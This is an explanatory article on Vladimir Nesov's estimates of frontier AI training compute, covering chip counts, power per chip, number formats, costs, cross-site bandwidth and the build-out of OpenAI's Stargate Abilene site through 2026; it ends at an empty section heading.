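# Vladimir Nesov's estimates of frontier AI datacenters, power and training compute

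## How chip counts and power figures become an estimate of training compute

Vladimir Nesov, who posts as Vladimir_Nesov on the discussion forum LessWrong, estimates how much computation the largest AI training runs can use. The companies behind these runs rarely publish the figure, so he works from public evidence: company posts, aerial photographs of building sites, interviews, Nvidia's chip specifications and estimates from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. His numbers mostly describe what a set of machines could train, not what a company actually trained on them, which is often unknown.

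The quantity in question is a count of arithmetic operations. FLOPs (floating-point operations) are the total over a whole training run; FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. Nesov writes the totals in the form 2e25, meaning 2 followed by 25 zeros. Most of his estimates concern pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The formula is a single multiplication:

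**training FLOPs = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

The estimate counts only the chips in one training system, which are those that can work together on a single run, at one site or several linked sites. A company's total stock would be too high a count, because much of it serves users or runs small experiments at scattered sites. The figure for peak FLOP/s comes from the manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run achieves, and Nesov usually assumes 40%. *100,000 H100 Clusters*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel and Nishball, 2024), gives the same figure for very large runs using 16-bit numbers. The other 60% is lost to waiting on the network, slow or broken machines, repeated calculations and inefficient software.

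In Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), the standard training run lasts 3.5 months, or about 9.2 million seconds. Together, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 1e15 FLOP/s each have a peak of 1e20 FLOP/s. At 40% of that peak, or 4e19 FLOP/s, they would perform 3.7e26 FLOPs in 3.5 months. Nesov writes "about 3e26". The table gives the same calculation for three generations of hardware, using the chips' rates in BF16, a 16-bit number format.

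| Training system | Chips | Peak BF16 FLOP/s per chip | Result of the formula | Nesov's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100s, 2022 | 24,000 | 0.3e15 | 2.6e25 | about 2e25 |
| H100s, 2024 | 100,000 | 1e15 | 3.7e26 | about 3e26 |
| Blackwell chips, 2026 | 400,000–500,000 | 2.5e15 | 3.7e27–4.6e27 | about 4e27 |

His rounding shifts figures by as much as a quarter, which is tolerable when each system is more than ten times the one before. The A100 row is his figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI pretrained in 2022. Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis reach 2.15e25 FLOP for the same model from about 20,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days, which implies a utilisation of 40 to 44%. This supports Nesov's figure less than an independent estimate would, because he took his count of 24,000 A100s from SemiAnalysis.

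In the Blackwell row, "chip" means one package holding two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A GB200 superchip normally holds two such chips and a CPU. Most people had used "GPU" for the whole package, but at Nvidia's 2025 conference its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for using it to mean a single die, so a bare count of GPUs can now be wrong by a factor of two. Similar confusion affected early reports on Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI site in Texas that the table's last row is based on. Nvidia sells the chips in a rack called the GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 of them into a scale-up domain, a group joined by the fastest network available. Nesov calls this a "scale-up world". H100 servers joined only eight chips. The formula has no separate term for the size of the domain, though it affects which models a system can run efficiently.

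### Checking the count against the power

Reports on a site often give both its power and its number of chips, so each figure can be used to check the other for errors. The two are related by all-in power, which is the power of the whole site, including networking and cooling, divided by the number of chips.

Nesov uses about 1.5 kW per H100. Patel and Nishball add up the components. The chip draws 700 W, its share of the server draws about 575 W, and storage, switches and other equipment add about 10%, for a total of 1.4 kW. They put a 100,000-chip system at roughly 150 MW, which covers only the computing equipment. They estimate that the system would use 1.59 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 180 MW, so they presumably allow another 30 MW for cooling and losses.

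A GB200 site needs more power per chip. Nesov takes 2.0 kW from an interview with Dylan Patel and 2.3 kW from a slide of Huang's that showed 85,000 GPUs in 100 MW. "GPU" on the slide must mean a die, because otherwise each chip's share of the site's power would be 1.18 kW, slightly less than a Blackwell chip can draw by itself. In Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a GB200 rack takes 140 kW, or 1.9 kW per chip, which is close to the lower estimate.

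At Nesov's 2.0 to 2.3 kW per chip, 400,000 chips need 800 to 920 MW. If a report placed them on a 200 MW site, each would have 500 W, less than half of what the chip alone can use, so either the chip count or the site's power would have to be wrong. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, allows more power per chip, with 3.7 million GB200 chips in 10 GW, or 2.7 kW each. At that rate, a 1 GW site holds 370,000 chips, compared with 435,000 to 500,000 under Nesov's range.

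Meta has since published figures from a real cluster. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes 83,000 GB200 GPUs (here meaning whole chips) in a 150 MW datacenter. Dividing power by chip count gives 1.8 kW per chip, below Nesov's range.

Much of the gap comes from Meta's choice to run its chips below full power. A GB200 chip can draw up to 1,200 W, but Meta's engineers planned for a limit of 960 W and raised it to 1,020 W once the cluster was running. Their simulations had shown that cutting a chip's power by 17%, from 1,200 W to 1,000 W, slows it by 5%, so more chips running at lower power can do more work on the same total supply. In Meta's planning table, the same 150 MW supports only 74,000 GB200 chips at the full 1,200 W, or 2.0 kW each, compared with 108,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each.

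The 150 MW budget covers computing equipment but not cooling. The site's 60 main switchboards are each rated at about 3 MW for equipment and cooling together, for a total of about 180 MW, or nearly 2.2 kW per installed chip.

So the range still holds, with a caveat about how operators behave. From power alone, Nesov's figures would have given an estimate of 65,000 to 75,000 chips for Meta's 150 MW site, which is 10 to 21% too few. The error in compute would have been smaller at the low-power end of his range, because the extra chips run slower. Ardestani and colleagues say the 960 W limit raises total throughput by around 11%. In their table, one GB200 is equivalent to 2.4 to 2.5 H100s, close to the ratio of 2.5 in Nesov's peak figures. By the formula, the cluster could train a model of about 8e26 FLOPs in 3.5 months, though a model trained there may have used any fraction of that.

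### Number format, sparsity and length of run

Power gives the chip count to within perhaps 20 or 30%. Other inputs can change the compute estimate by a factor of two or more, most importantly the number format. BF16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits. Fewer bits usually mean more operations per second on the same chip, but less precision. On both the H100 and Blackwell, FP8 runs at twice the BF16 rate, which for a Blackwell chip means 5e15 FLOP/s instead of 2.5e15. On the GB200, FP4 doubles the rate again, to 10e15. Nesov often gives both BF16 and FP8 totals because outsiders seldom know which format a company used. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of early 2025, his evidence for FP8 was a hint in the launch video.

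FP8 doubles the peak rate, but Patel and Nishball report utilisation of up to 35%, against 40% in 16-bit formats, so training speeds up by at most 1.75 times. Meta gained much less when it trained Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs. It disclosed 390e12 FLOP/s per GPU, which Nesov calculated as 20% utilisation. A BF16 run at his usual 40% would have delivered 400e12, so on this measure Meta gained nothing by switching to FP8. He blamed the model's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text and is harder to train efficiently.

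Behemoth is also an example of a company using far less compute than it had. Nesov estimated the run at 5e25 FLOPs over about two months. He believed that Meta had at least 100,000 H100s by then, enough for six times as much. He could estimate the run directly because Meta had published the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOPs per active parameter (an adjustable number in the part of the network in use) for each token, or word fragment, of data. With 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, that gives 5.2e25. When a company discloses such figures, they are much better evidence about the model than the size of the datacenter.

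The choice of format will matter more for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. Its FP8 rate of 17.5e15 FLOP/s is about 4.4 times its BF16 rate, compared with 2 times for earlier chips. Nesov reads this as a bet by Nvidia that developers can now pretrain their largest models reliably in FP8. He has been more cautious about FP4. In a May 2025 paper, doing most of a run in FP4 and finishing it in BF16 matched the results of BF16, but he thought it risky to try this for the first time on the largest run yet attempted.

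Chip makers often advertise a sparse peak, which assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. Estimates of pretraining compute need the dense peak, which assumes no skipping and is half as large on the H100 and Blackwell. Mistaking Blackwell's sparse FP8 peak for its dense BF16 peak would overstate a training run's compute fourfold. The ratio of sparse to dense performance can also change between chip generations. Nvidia announced one planned Rubin rack at 8e18 FP4 FLOP/s, which Nesov took to be sparse and halved to 4e18. SemiAnalysis gave 5.3e18 for the same rack, and he then found that its analysts were using a sparse-to-dense ratio of 3 to 2 for Rubin.

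The compute estimate is proportional to the length of the training run. Nesov has used 3, 3.5 and 4 months in different places, and 4 months gives a third more compute than 3.

Together these choices explain why his figures for Abilene run from 4e27 to 1e28 FLOPs:

- 400,000 chips in BF16 for 3.5 months give 3.7e27, his "about 4e27".
- 500,000 chips, the top of his range for the site, give 4.6e27.
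- The same 500,000 chips running for 4 months give 5.3e27.
- The same run in FP8, still at 40% utilisation, gives 1.05e28.

The last step has the largest effect on the estimate, and Behemoth casts doubt on it. At Behemoth's 20% utilisation, the estimate for the FP8 run falls back to 5.3e27 FLOPs. Epoch AI reaches a similar figure by a different method. It estimates that a 10 GW system could do 5e28 FLOPs in about 100 days, or 5e27 per gigawatt, assuming fewer chips per gigawatt than Nesov does, 30% utilisation and a speed per chip that matches Blackwell's FP8 rate. An estimate of around 5e27 for a gigawatt of GB200s therefore looks fairly robust. The 1e28 estimate depends on a company getting FP8 to work at full efficiency on its largest run.

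### What a system costs and what a run costs

Nesov estimates that a system of 100,000 H100s costs about $5bn to build. Using it for three months, long enough for a 3e26 FLOP training run, costs about $500m, or roughly $2.30 per chip per hour. "Training cost" can mean either the $5bn or the $500m, which differ by a factor of ten.

The larger one breaks down as follows. In a reference design for 1,024 H100s, the servers cost $33,800 per chip and the networking $8,200. Nesov adds $2,000 per chip to network a much bigger system, and $5,000 for land, buildings, power and cooling. The total is $49,000 per chip, or $4.9bn. Patel and Nishball put the servers alone at more than $4bn. Electricity is a small expense by comparison. They estimate it at $124m for a full year, which would be about $36m for a run of 3.5 months.

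The $500m is the better measure of the cost of training one model. But the run needs exclusive use of the whole system for those months, so someone must first raise the $5bn for it. The rest of the time, the chips can serve users or run experiments, so the investment does not depend on a single model. Nesov notes that this is somewhat wasteful, because one enormous campus is far from most of the world's users.

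*Slowdown After 2028* puts the cost of GB200 systems at about $4m per rack, or $55,000 per chip. Each chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100, so 1e15 FLOP/s of computing speed costs $22,000, about half the $45,000 that the same post gives for the H100. At that price, 400,000 to 500,000 chips cost $22–28bn. Nesov later decided that this left out most of the cost of the buildings, power supply and cooling, about $15bn at Abilene, and raised his estimate for the site to $40–45bn.

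## 2023–2024: from 100,000-GPU clusters to a forecast of one-gigawatt training systems

Nesov's cluster estimates date back at least to July 2024, when he put the cost of 100,000 H100s at $4bn, a little below his later $5bn. *Musings on LLM Scale (Jul 2024)* (Nesov, 2024) starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that training a current model cost about $100m and that some models then in training would cost more like $1bn. Nesov calculated that at $40,000 per H100, including its share of the datacenter, $1bn pays for 25,000 chips, which need about 40 MW. Renting them for 80 days at $2 an hour each costs the $100m.

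He estimated that such a run would perform 9e25 FLOPs in BF16, but he used 2e15 FLOP/s per H100, the chip's sparse peak. He noticed that SemiAnalysis had a figure half as large and suspected that a footnote about sparsity might explain the difference, but he kept his own number and only later switched to 1e15. The error had little effect on the estimate because he also assumed only 30% utilisation. With his later inputs, the same run comes to 7e25 FLOPs.

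In July, Nesov doubted that anyone had a single cluster of 100,000 H100s yet. Looking back, he estimated that the largest clusters between mid-2023 and early 2024 typically had about 20,000 H100s, enough for 8e25 FLOPs in four months, or four times the compute used to train GPT-4.

### The large systems of 2024

By the end of the year, he thought several companies had reached 100,000 chips. One was Microsoft, whose campus at Goodyear, Arizona, served OpenAI. In *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov relied on Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis for the claim that three buildings there were full of H100s and used 48 MW each. That makes 144 MW in total, enough for about 100,000 chips at 1.4 to 1.5 kW each. He guessed that the site had come online around May 2024.

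Later evidence suggests that he was too early. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, last updated in July 2026, reconstructs the site's history from satellite images and other public evidence. It shows only two buildings in operation in January 2025, with 81 MW and the computing power of 58,000 H100s. The third and fourth opened around September 2025 and brought the total to 205,000 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis has since described the same sequence, with H100s in 2023, the similar H200s in 2024 and two buildings of GB200s in 2025. So Goodyear probably never held 100,000 H100s, and in 2024 it had a little over half the computing power Nesov estimated.

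Nesov attributed GPT-4.5 to a system of about 100,000 H100s. With only 58,000 at Goodyear, a 3.5-month run would provide 2.1e26 FLOPs instead of 3.7e26. OpenAI may also have used other sites, or FP8. Microsoft indicated in May 2026 that it had trained its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, at Goodyear. Epoch AI's page places no other model there.

The other big cluster in Nesov's survey was the one Amazon was building for Anthropic with 400,000 of its own Trainium 2 chips. Each chip performs 0.65e15 FLOP/s in BF16, so together they match about 250,000 H100s. Nesov checked the chip count against the site's power using SemiAnalysis's figure of 24 to 27 kW for every 32 chips, or 150 MW or slightly more for 200,000 chips. The seven buildings in the northern part of Amazon's New Carlisle site had 65 MW each, together enough for up to 600,000 chips, so he concluded that all 400,000 would fit there without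 the second phase of construction.

Anthropic had announced that the cluster would deliver more than five times the computing power used for its current models. Nesov inferred that Anthropic had trained those models on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, and therefore with 1e26 to 2e26 FLOPs over two to four months. Since Anthropic wrote "more than", 50,000 is an upper limit. He expected the new cluster to produce models trained with 5e26 to 1e27 FLOPs in mid to late 2025.

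A commenter's estimate cast doubt on whether Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. The commenter, called romeo, estimated from OpenAI's reported costs that it was renting an average of 274,000 H100s throughout 2024, far more than Goodyear held. Nesov replied that he was comparing only the two companies' largest training systems, and that the rest of OpenAI's chips could be in scattered clusters of 16 to 4,096.

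### Would power at a single site stop the growth?

A 100,000-chip system already needed as much power as the largest datacenters then in use. In *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum in April, Riché (2024) argued that power would soon become a bottleneck. He assumed that GPT-5 would use ten times as many GPUs as GPT-4, or about 250,000 GPUs and 250 MW. The next tenfold step would need 2.5 GW, the output of two or three nuclear reactors. If a company took four years to build that, its number of GPUs would grow by only 1.8 times a year. Including better chips and software, Riché projected that after GPT-5 effective compute would grow fourfold a year, compared with about sixfold under the pre-ChatGPT investment trend.

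He gave the claim a probability of 33%, partly because companies might spread a run over several datacenters. He then added a note that comments by Nesov and Erich Grunewald showed why it was "likely wrong, since decentralized training seems to be solved".

Nesov had been a little more cautious. In his comment on *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, he described distributed training as close enough to solved that a project costing over a billion dollars might get it working on schedule. He argued that its rarity was poor evidence that it was hard, because companies had rarely needed it. He also quoted Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0, in which the company reported training Gemini Ultra, the largest version, on chips in multiple datacenters.

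If a company can link sites, it no longer needs to find all its power in one place, and money limits scaling more than power does. Nesov pointed out that the world produces about 20,000 GW of power, and that enough H100s to use 1% of it would cost trillions of dollars. The 20,000 GW covers all energy. Electricity is about a sixth of that, but even 1% of the electricity would supply a system costing around $1 trillion. He thought scaling beyond $10–50bn depended on whether models' usefulness kept increasing enough.

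In late 2024 Nesov took the opposite position on linked sites. He wrote in a reply to romeo that "training as it's currently done needs to happen within a single cluster", though he added that this might change soon. Aaron_Scher replied that this was probably wrong and cited Gemini 1.0, using the same passage that Nesov had quoted in both April and July. Nesov didn't defend his claim, but noted that "cluster" was already a loose term, because even Meta's machines for Llama 3 consisted of groups of 3,072 GPUs with slower connections between the groups. He then discussed how fast a link between sites would have to be.

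### The bandwidth calculation

When several sites train one model, each can keep a full copy and process a share of every minibatch, the text used for one update. The sites need to exchange only their gradients, which specify how to adjust each parameter. They average these once per update and all make the same change. Nesov argued that with several seconds between updates, network delay hardly matters and the possible constraint is bandwidth.

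Nesov started with Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. At four bytes per parameter, its gradients take up 1.6 TB. Updates were about six seconds apart, and he allowed one second to exchange the gradients, which requires about 12 terabits per second (Tbps). A single optical fibre can carry roughly that much, and overland cables contain hundreds of fibres.

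He then scaled this up to 500,000 B200s, a version of the Blackwell chip:

1. The system has 80 times the computing speed of Meta's. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, by which model size and training data should grow in step, the best model for it is about 9 times larger (the square root of 80). That means 3.5 trillion parameters and 15 TB of gradients.
2. One scale-up domain now has 72 chips where Meta's had 8, and each chip is 2.5 times faster, so a domain does about 22 times as much work per second. With a model 9 times larger, it finishes its part of the minibatch 2.5 times sooner.
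3. The time for the exchange shrinks by the same factor, from 1 second to 0.4 seconds. Sending 15 TB in 0.4 seconds takes 300 Tbps.

Larger minibatches would leave more time between exchanges, but they make each token of training data less useful, and Nesov suspected that Llama 3's minibatches were already too large. Training for longer doesn't change the required rate of data exchange, because a run four times as long calls for a model twice the size, which doubles both the size of the gradients and the time between updates.

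Some ocean-floor cables carry hundreds of terabits per second, so 300 Tbps was possible, but he warned that companies might have to lay new cables, and that permits and construction could take a long time. The 300 Tbps estimate assumes that communication takes up only one-sixth of each cycle. If the exchange could overlap fully with computation, about 50 Tbps would be enough. The 300 Tbps estimate is too low for a mixture-of-experts model, however, because such a model has many more parameters to synchronise for the same amount of computation.

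In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning to train across several campuses. They were more worried than Nesov about delay, and thought the 43 milliseconds a signal needs to cross the United States and return would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. On Nesov's figures, updates would be 2.4 seconds apart, so one round trip adds less than 2% to that interval. Failures and slow chips look like a bigger problem, and his calculation leaves them out. Patel and colleagues describe a ByteDance run in which utilisation fell from 40% to 30% as more chips slowed down, because every chip has to wait for the slowest. This can happen at a single site too, but linking sites adds more equipment that can fail.

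In a later study, Epoch AI did a similar calculation for the 10 GW system mentioned earlier, spread over 23 sites next to gas power plants in the eastern United States. The table compares this system with Nesov's two cases. Some entries are calculated from the other numbers given.

| | Llama 3 405B | Nesov's 1 GW system | Epoch AI's 10 GW system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,000 H100s | 500,000 B200s | 3.7 million GB200 chips |
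| Parameters | 405 billion | 3.5 trillion | 72 trillion, 4 trillion active |
| Gradients per update | 1.6 TB | 15 TB | about 144 TB |
| Time between updates | 6 s | 2.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Time for the exchange | 1 s | 0.4 s | 0.22 s |
| Bandwidth | 12 Tbps | 300 Tbps | 6,000 Tbps |

Epoch AI's estimate of the required bandwidth is 20 times Nesov's, mostly because it assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 20 times as many parameters. Epoch AI also allows about half as much time for each exchange, but its figures imply two bytes per parameter instead of four, so these two differences roughly cancel. Even with this much bandwidth, Epoch AI estimates that the 4,800 km network would cost $410m, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the datacenters. The exchanges would add at most five days to the 100-day run.

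That supports Riché's correction. Limited power at any one site is unlikely to stop scaling, although it can slow and complicate the work. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses where possible, because linked sites need more permits and engineering and have more points of failure.

In 2024, Epoch AI also studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It found that runs of 2e29 FLOPs, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by then. Power was likely to be the first constraint, ahead of chip production. A single campus might have 1 to 5 GW, while a company drawing on sites across the country could get 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOPs. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

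### From one gigawatt to five

In autumn 2024, Leon Lang posted on his LessWrong shortform about a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had pitched 5 GW datacenters to the US government. Lang compared this with a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of a $1 trillion cluster around 2030 that would need 100 GW. Nesov replied that at $4bn per 150 MW, $1 trillion buys 37 GW, or about seven 5 GW datacenters linked together. He still found 100 GW reasonable as a total, since more than one company would be building and they would also need datacenters to serve users.

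Nesov laid out three more steps, from 150 MW to 1 GW, then 5 GW, then 35 GW, with models trained with 7e27, 5e28 and 3e29 FLOPs. At 18 to 24 months per step, the last system would arrive in 2029 or 2030. These steps depend on the price per gigawatt staying near that of an H100 system. By December he estimated that a 1 GW system would cost $30–50bn. At that price, $1 trillion would buy only 20 to 33 GW.

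*What o3 Becomes by 2028* (Nesov, 2024) concentrated on the first two steps. It appeared on 22 December, just after OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The 1 GW step seemed to be already under way. Microsoft might be building a site for 300,000 B200s in 2025, within a linked system of 500,000 to 700,000. At 200 MW per 100,000 chips, the site would need 600 MW and the whole system up to 1.4 GW. Google had two groups of neighbouring sites, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska, each growing to about 1 GW. Nesov expected both groups to reach that size by the end of 2025, while Patel and colleagues had given 2026 for the Iowa and Nebraska group. These systems would start producing models trained with 5e27 FLOPs in 2026, 250 times the compute of GPT-4.

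The next step was a 5 GW system costing about $150bn, ready for training by 2028 or perhaps late 2027, that could train a 5e28 FLOPs model. That is ten times the compute of the 1 GW system for five times the power, so the forecast assumes chips that do about twice as much per watt, or a longer run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that 5 GW could support 2e29 FLOPs by 2030, but with FP8 and a run of over 300 days. With BF16 and a four-month run, which Nesov uses for smaller systems in the post, Epoch AI's figure falls to about 4e28, close to Nesov's.

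Funding for it was much less certain. The largest cloud companies were each spending $30–50bn a year on construction and equipment of all kinds, so a 1 GW system would already take about a year's budget. Nesov thought $100–200bn for one training system was too much "without a stronger case", even compared with six years of spending ($200–300bn). He saw the beginnings of that case in o3. It had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, though its base model was plausibly pretrained with only 8e25 to 4e26 FLOPs. The same methods might do far better with much larger models.

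Nesov opens the post by stating without qualification that the $150bn systems will be built in 2026–2027, but his later argument is conditional. Companies might approve the systems because of results from o3's successors. If they still hesitated in 2026, the models trained with 5e27 FLOPs on the 1 GW systems would give them another reason to go ahead. He thought scaling might slow before 2028 only if companies remained unconvinced after seeing those models. He expected there to be enough text for training runs of up to about 6e27 FLOPs, and possibly 5e28 with heavy repetition. In 2025 he became more doubtful about the funding, and called a $150bn system in 2028 "only borderline plausible".

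## 2025: counting the chips at Stargate Abilene

In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a programme to build its own datacenters. The first site is in Abilene, Texas. According to Baxtel, a datacenter directory, the developer Crusoe built eight buildings there on a campus owned by Lancium. Crusoe leases the buildings to Oracle, which owns the chips and runs them for OpenAI.

After the announcement, Nesov revised his forecast from a month earlier that Microsoft would supply OpenAI with a linked system of up to 700,000 chips. He now thought Microsoft's new datacenters would mostly serve users and were unlikely to join Abilene in a single training system. That left OpenAI with the part of Abilene built by the end of 2025, which he estimated at 400 to 600 MW, or 200,000 to 300,000 Blackwell chips. Google might start 2026 with a system about twice as large.

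Nesov had little evidence for his estimate. In July 2024, Crusoe had mentioned 200 MW and written that each building could operate up to 100,000 GPUs. Nesov took a GPU to mean a whole chip, at 2 kW each, so 200 MW seemed to be the power for one building. Pictures of the site showed two buildings. Dylan Patel had also said that the largest OpenAI site under construction for 2025 could hold 300,000 GB200 chips, which matches the top of Nesov's range.

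### What is a GB200?

In March, Bloomberg reported much smaller numbers for Abilene, with 16,000 GB200s by summer 2025 and 64,000 by the end of 2026. If a GB200 is one chip, 64,000 of them are as fast as 160,000 H100s. Elon Musk's xAI already had 200,000 H100s and H200s at Colossus, its site in Memphis.

The figure of 16,000 chips surprised Nesov because they would cost only about $1bn and OpenAI could afford far more. He reasoned that if Bloomberg was right, OpenAI would have to train on Microsoft's machines in 2025. A model with 100 times GPT-4's compute, or 2e27 FLOPs, would then probably not appear that year, regardless of which model OpenAI named GPT-5.

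A commenter on LessWrong thought Nesov had misread the unit. Nvidia's specifications define a GB200 as a two-chip superchip, the commenter said, so 16,000 GB200s would be 32,000 chips, equivalent to 80,000 H100s. The commenter agreed that this was still very low and suspected that Bloomberg had counted only some of the hardware, perhaps Oracle's contribution. Nesov accepted that "GB200 superchip" means two chips, but pointed out that people also write "100K GB200 GPUs" or "100K GB200 cluster", which could refer to either chips or superchips. The commenter came to agree that these phrases are ambiguous.

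A second post from Crusoe, also in March, gave Nesov enough detail to estimate the chip count. It described two buildings with a combined 200 MW or more, six more buildings to follow, and 1.2 GW for the whole site. It said each building could operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Read literally, that means 50,000 racks per building. The table shows the power each possible reading of that phrase would require, using Nesov's estimate of 2.0 to 2.3 kW per chip.

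| If the 50,000 units are | Chips per building | Power per building |
|---|---|---|
| compute dies | 25,000 | 50–58 MW |
| chips | 50,000 | 100–115 MW |
| superchips | 100,000 | 200–230 MW |
| NVL72 racks | 3.6 million | 7,200–8,300 MW |

Two buildings share a little over 200 MW, which is enough for about 50,000 chips in each. Crusoe's earlier figure of "100,000 GPUs" per building therefore referred to compute dies, two per chip, and Nesov's first estimate had counted every chip twice. Eight buildings would hold 400,000 chips and need 800 to 920 MW.

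Nesov then returned to Bloomberg's numbers. They grow fourfold, from 16,000 to 64,000, as the site grows from two buildings to eight, so he thought they might be correct counts of a unit larger than one chip. Groups of eight would make the totals 128,000 chips in 2025 and 512,000 in 2026. Nvidia had shown an eight-chip version of the GB200, but Abilene uses 72-chip racks, so someone would have had to confuse the two before the number reached Bloomberg. Nesov combined the two readings into a forecast of 100,000 to 128,000 chips by summer 2025 and 400,000 to 512,000 in 2026.

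The lower numbers had much better support. Crusoe's count agrees with the power of the first two buildings, while there is little evidence for the multiple of eight except that it brings Bloomberg's figures close to Crusoe's. Nesov's one reason to take the higher numbers seriously was that 512,000 chips would need 1.0 to 1.2 GW, and Crusoe had given 1.2 GW as the site's power.

Oracle's later deliveries point to 50,000 chips per building. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors in September 2026 that the company had delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in its latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. That implies about 69,000 in the earlier quarter and 200,000 across both. The number of buildings in service rose from two to six over roughly the same period, which works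 out to 50,000 chips for each of the four added buildings.

The 1.2 GW now has a simpler explanation too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026, lists 103 MW of IT power (for computing equipment but not cooling) per building, or 824 MW for eight buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates 200 MW of IT power with about 300 MW for the whole facility. At that ratio, the eight buildings would use about 1.24 GW in total.

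Nesov's 2.0 kW per chip is right for Abilene if it covers only the computing equipment, but the figure for the whole site is closer to 3 kW. Dividing Crusoe's 1.2 GW by 2.0 to 2.3 kW gives 520,000 to 600,000 chips, at least 30% too many.

### From the first building to the eighth

The revised chip count halved Nesov's estimate of the compute OpenAI could use to train a model in 2025. He calculated that 100,000 chips could perform 8e26 FLOPs in three months in BF16, or 1.6e27 in the less precise FP8 format, so OpenAI could train a model with about 2e27 FLOPs that year only by using FP8.

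Even that assumed the chips would be ready by summer. In June 2025, Nesov wrote in *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) that the first 100,000 chips were already online or about to be. Oracle was only starting to deliver racks that month. The table shows what happened next, as Epoch AI reconstructed it from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. The chip totals assume 50,000 chips per building.

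| Buildings | In operation from about | Total chips | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | 50,000 | 103 MW |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 100,000 | 206 MW |
| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | 200,000 | 412 MW |
| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | 300,000 | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | 400,000 | 824 MW |

The last row is the least certain. Magouyrk confirmed in September that Oracle had handed over six buildings, but gave no dates for the other two. Epoch AI estimated those dates by assuming that building 8 would take as long as building 3 had taken from a similar stage of construction. The evidence is therefore firm for 300,000 chips, and 400,000 is a reasonable estimate for late 2026.

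Sources disagree about when building 2 became fully operational. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe began putting up the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were operational, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. Epoch AI doubts that both were fully running by then, because a satellite image from late September 2025 still showed trucks and construction equipment around building 2. Either way, OpenAI ended 2025 with about 200 MW of computing equipment at Abilene, half the low end of Nesov's original range.

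Nesov estimated that the rest of the site would be finished between February and June 2026. He based this on a panel discussion in July 2025, at which Crusoe's chief executive said the other six buildings would be "coming online" in "just over 200 days". Nesov took this to mean perhaps 230 days, which gives the end of February. If the executive meant only that the buildings would be ready for their racks, installation would add three or four months, judging by how long xAI had needed at Colossus. By the end of June, only four of the eight buildings were running. If Epoch AI's November date is right, the site was finished about four months after the end of Nesov's range.

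Epoch AI had much better pictures and was also too optimistic. It listed buildings 3 and 4 as running from 1 April 2026. Three weeks after that date, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, and Epoch AI then moved those two buildings to late May, and buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from outside in March, but photographs that reliably show when a roof and cooling equipment are in place are poor evidence of when the chips inside are working.

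The site will not grow further for OpenAI, at least for now. OpenAI had planned to expand it to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW.

### One training system, and what it has trained

Adding up the chips in Abilene's eight buildings to estimate the largest possible training run looks justified. The total would be too high if each building were a separate cluster, but Oracle (2025) designed a network for large training runs that connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs in buildings within a two-kilometre radius, and installed it first at Abilene. An OpenAI vice president called the site "our joint supercluster".

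Oracle advertised the same network as delivering up to 16 zettaFLOPS (1.6e22 FLOP/s) with 800,000 GPUs. That is 2e16 FLOP/s per GPU, which is a Blackwell chip's sparse FP4 peak and eight times its dense BF16 peak. Abilene has half as many chips, so its peak for a BF16 training run is 1e21 FLOP/s, a sixteenth of the advertised number.

On the September call, Magouyrk said that OpenAI's recently released GPT-6 Astra "was trained at our site in Abilene". He did not say how many chips it used, or for how long. Training cannot have used the complete site, because only two buildings were running until about late May, and four over the summer. At Nesov's usual 40% utilisation, 3.5 months on two buildings gives 9e26 FLOPs in BF16 or 1.8e27 in FP8. The real total could be well below that, or somewhat above it if the final months of training also used buildings 3 and 4.

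If the last two buildings opened on 1 November 2026, the 3.5-month run Nesov had in mind for the complete site could not finish before mid-February 2027.

### What the site cost

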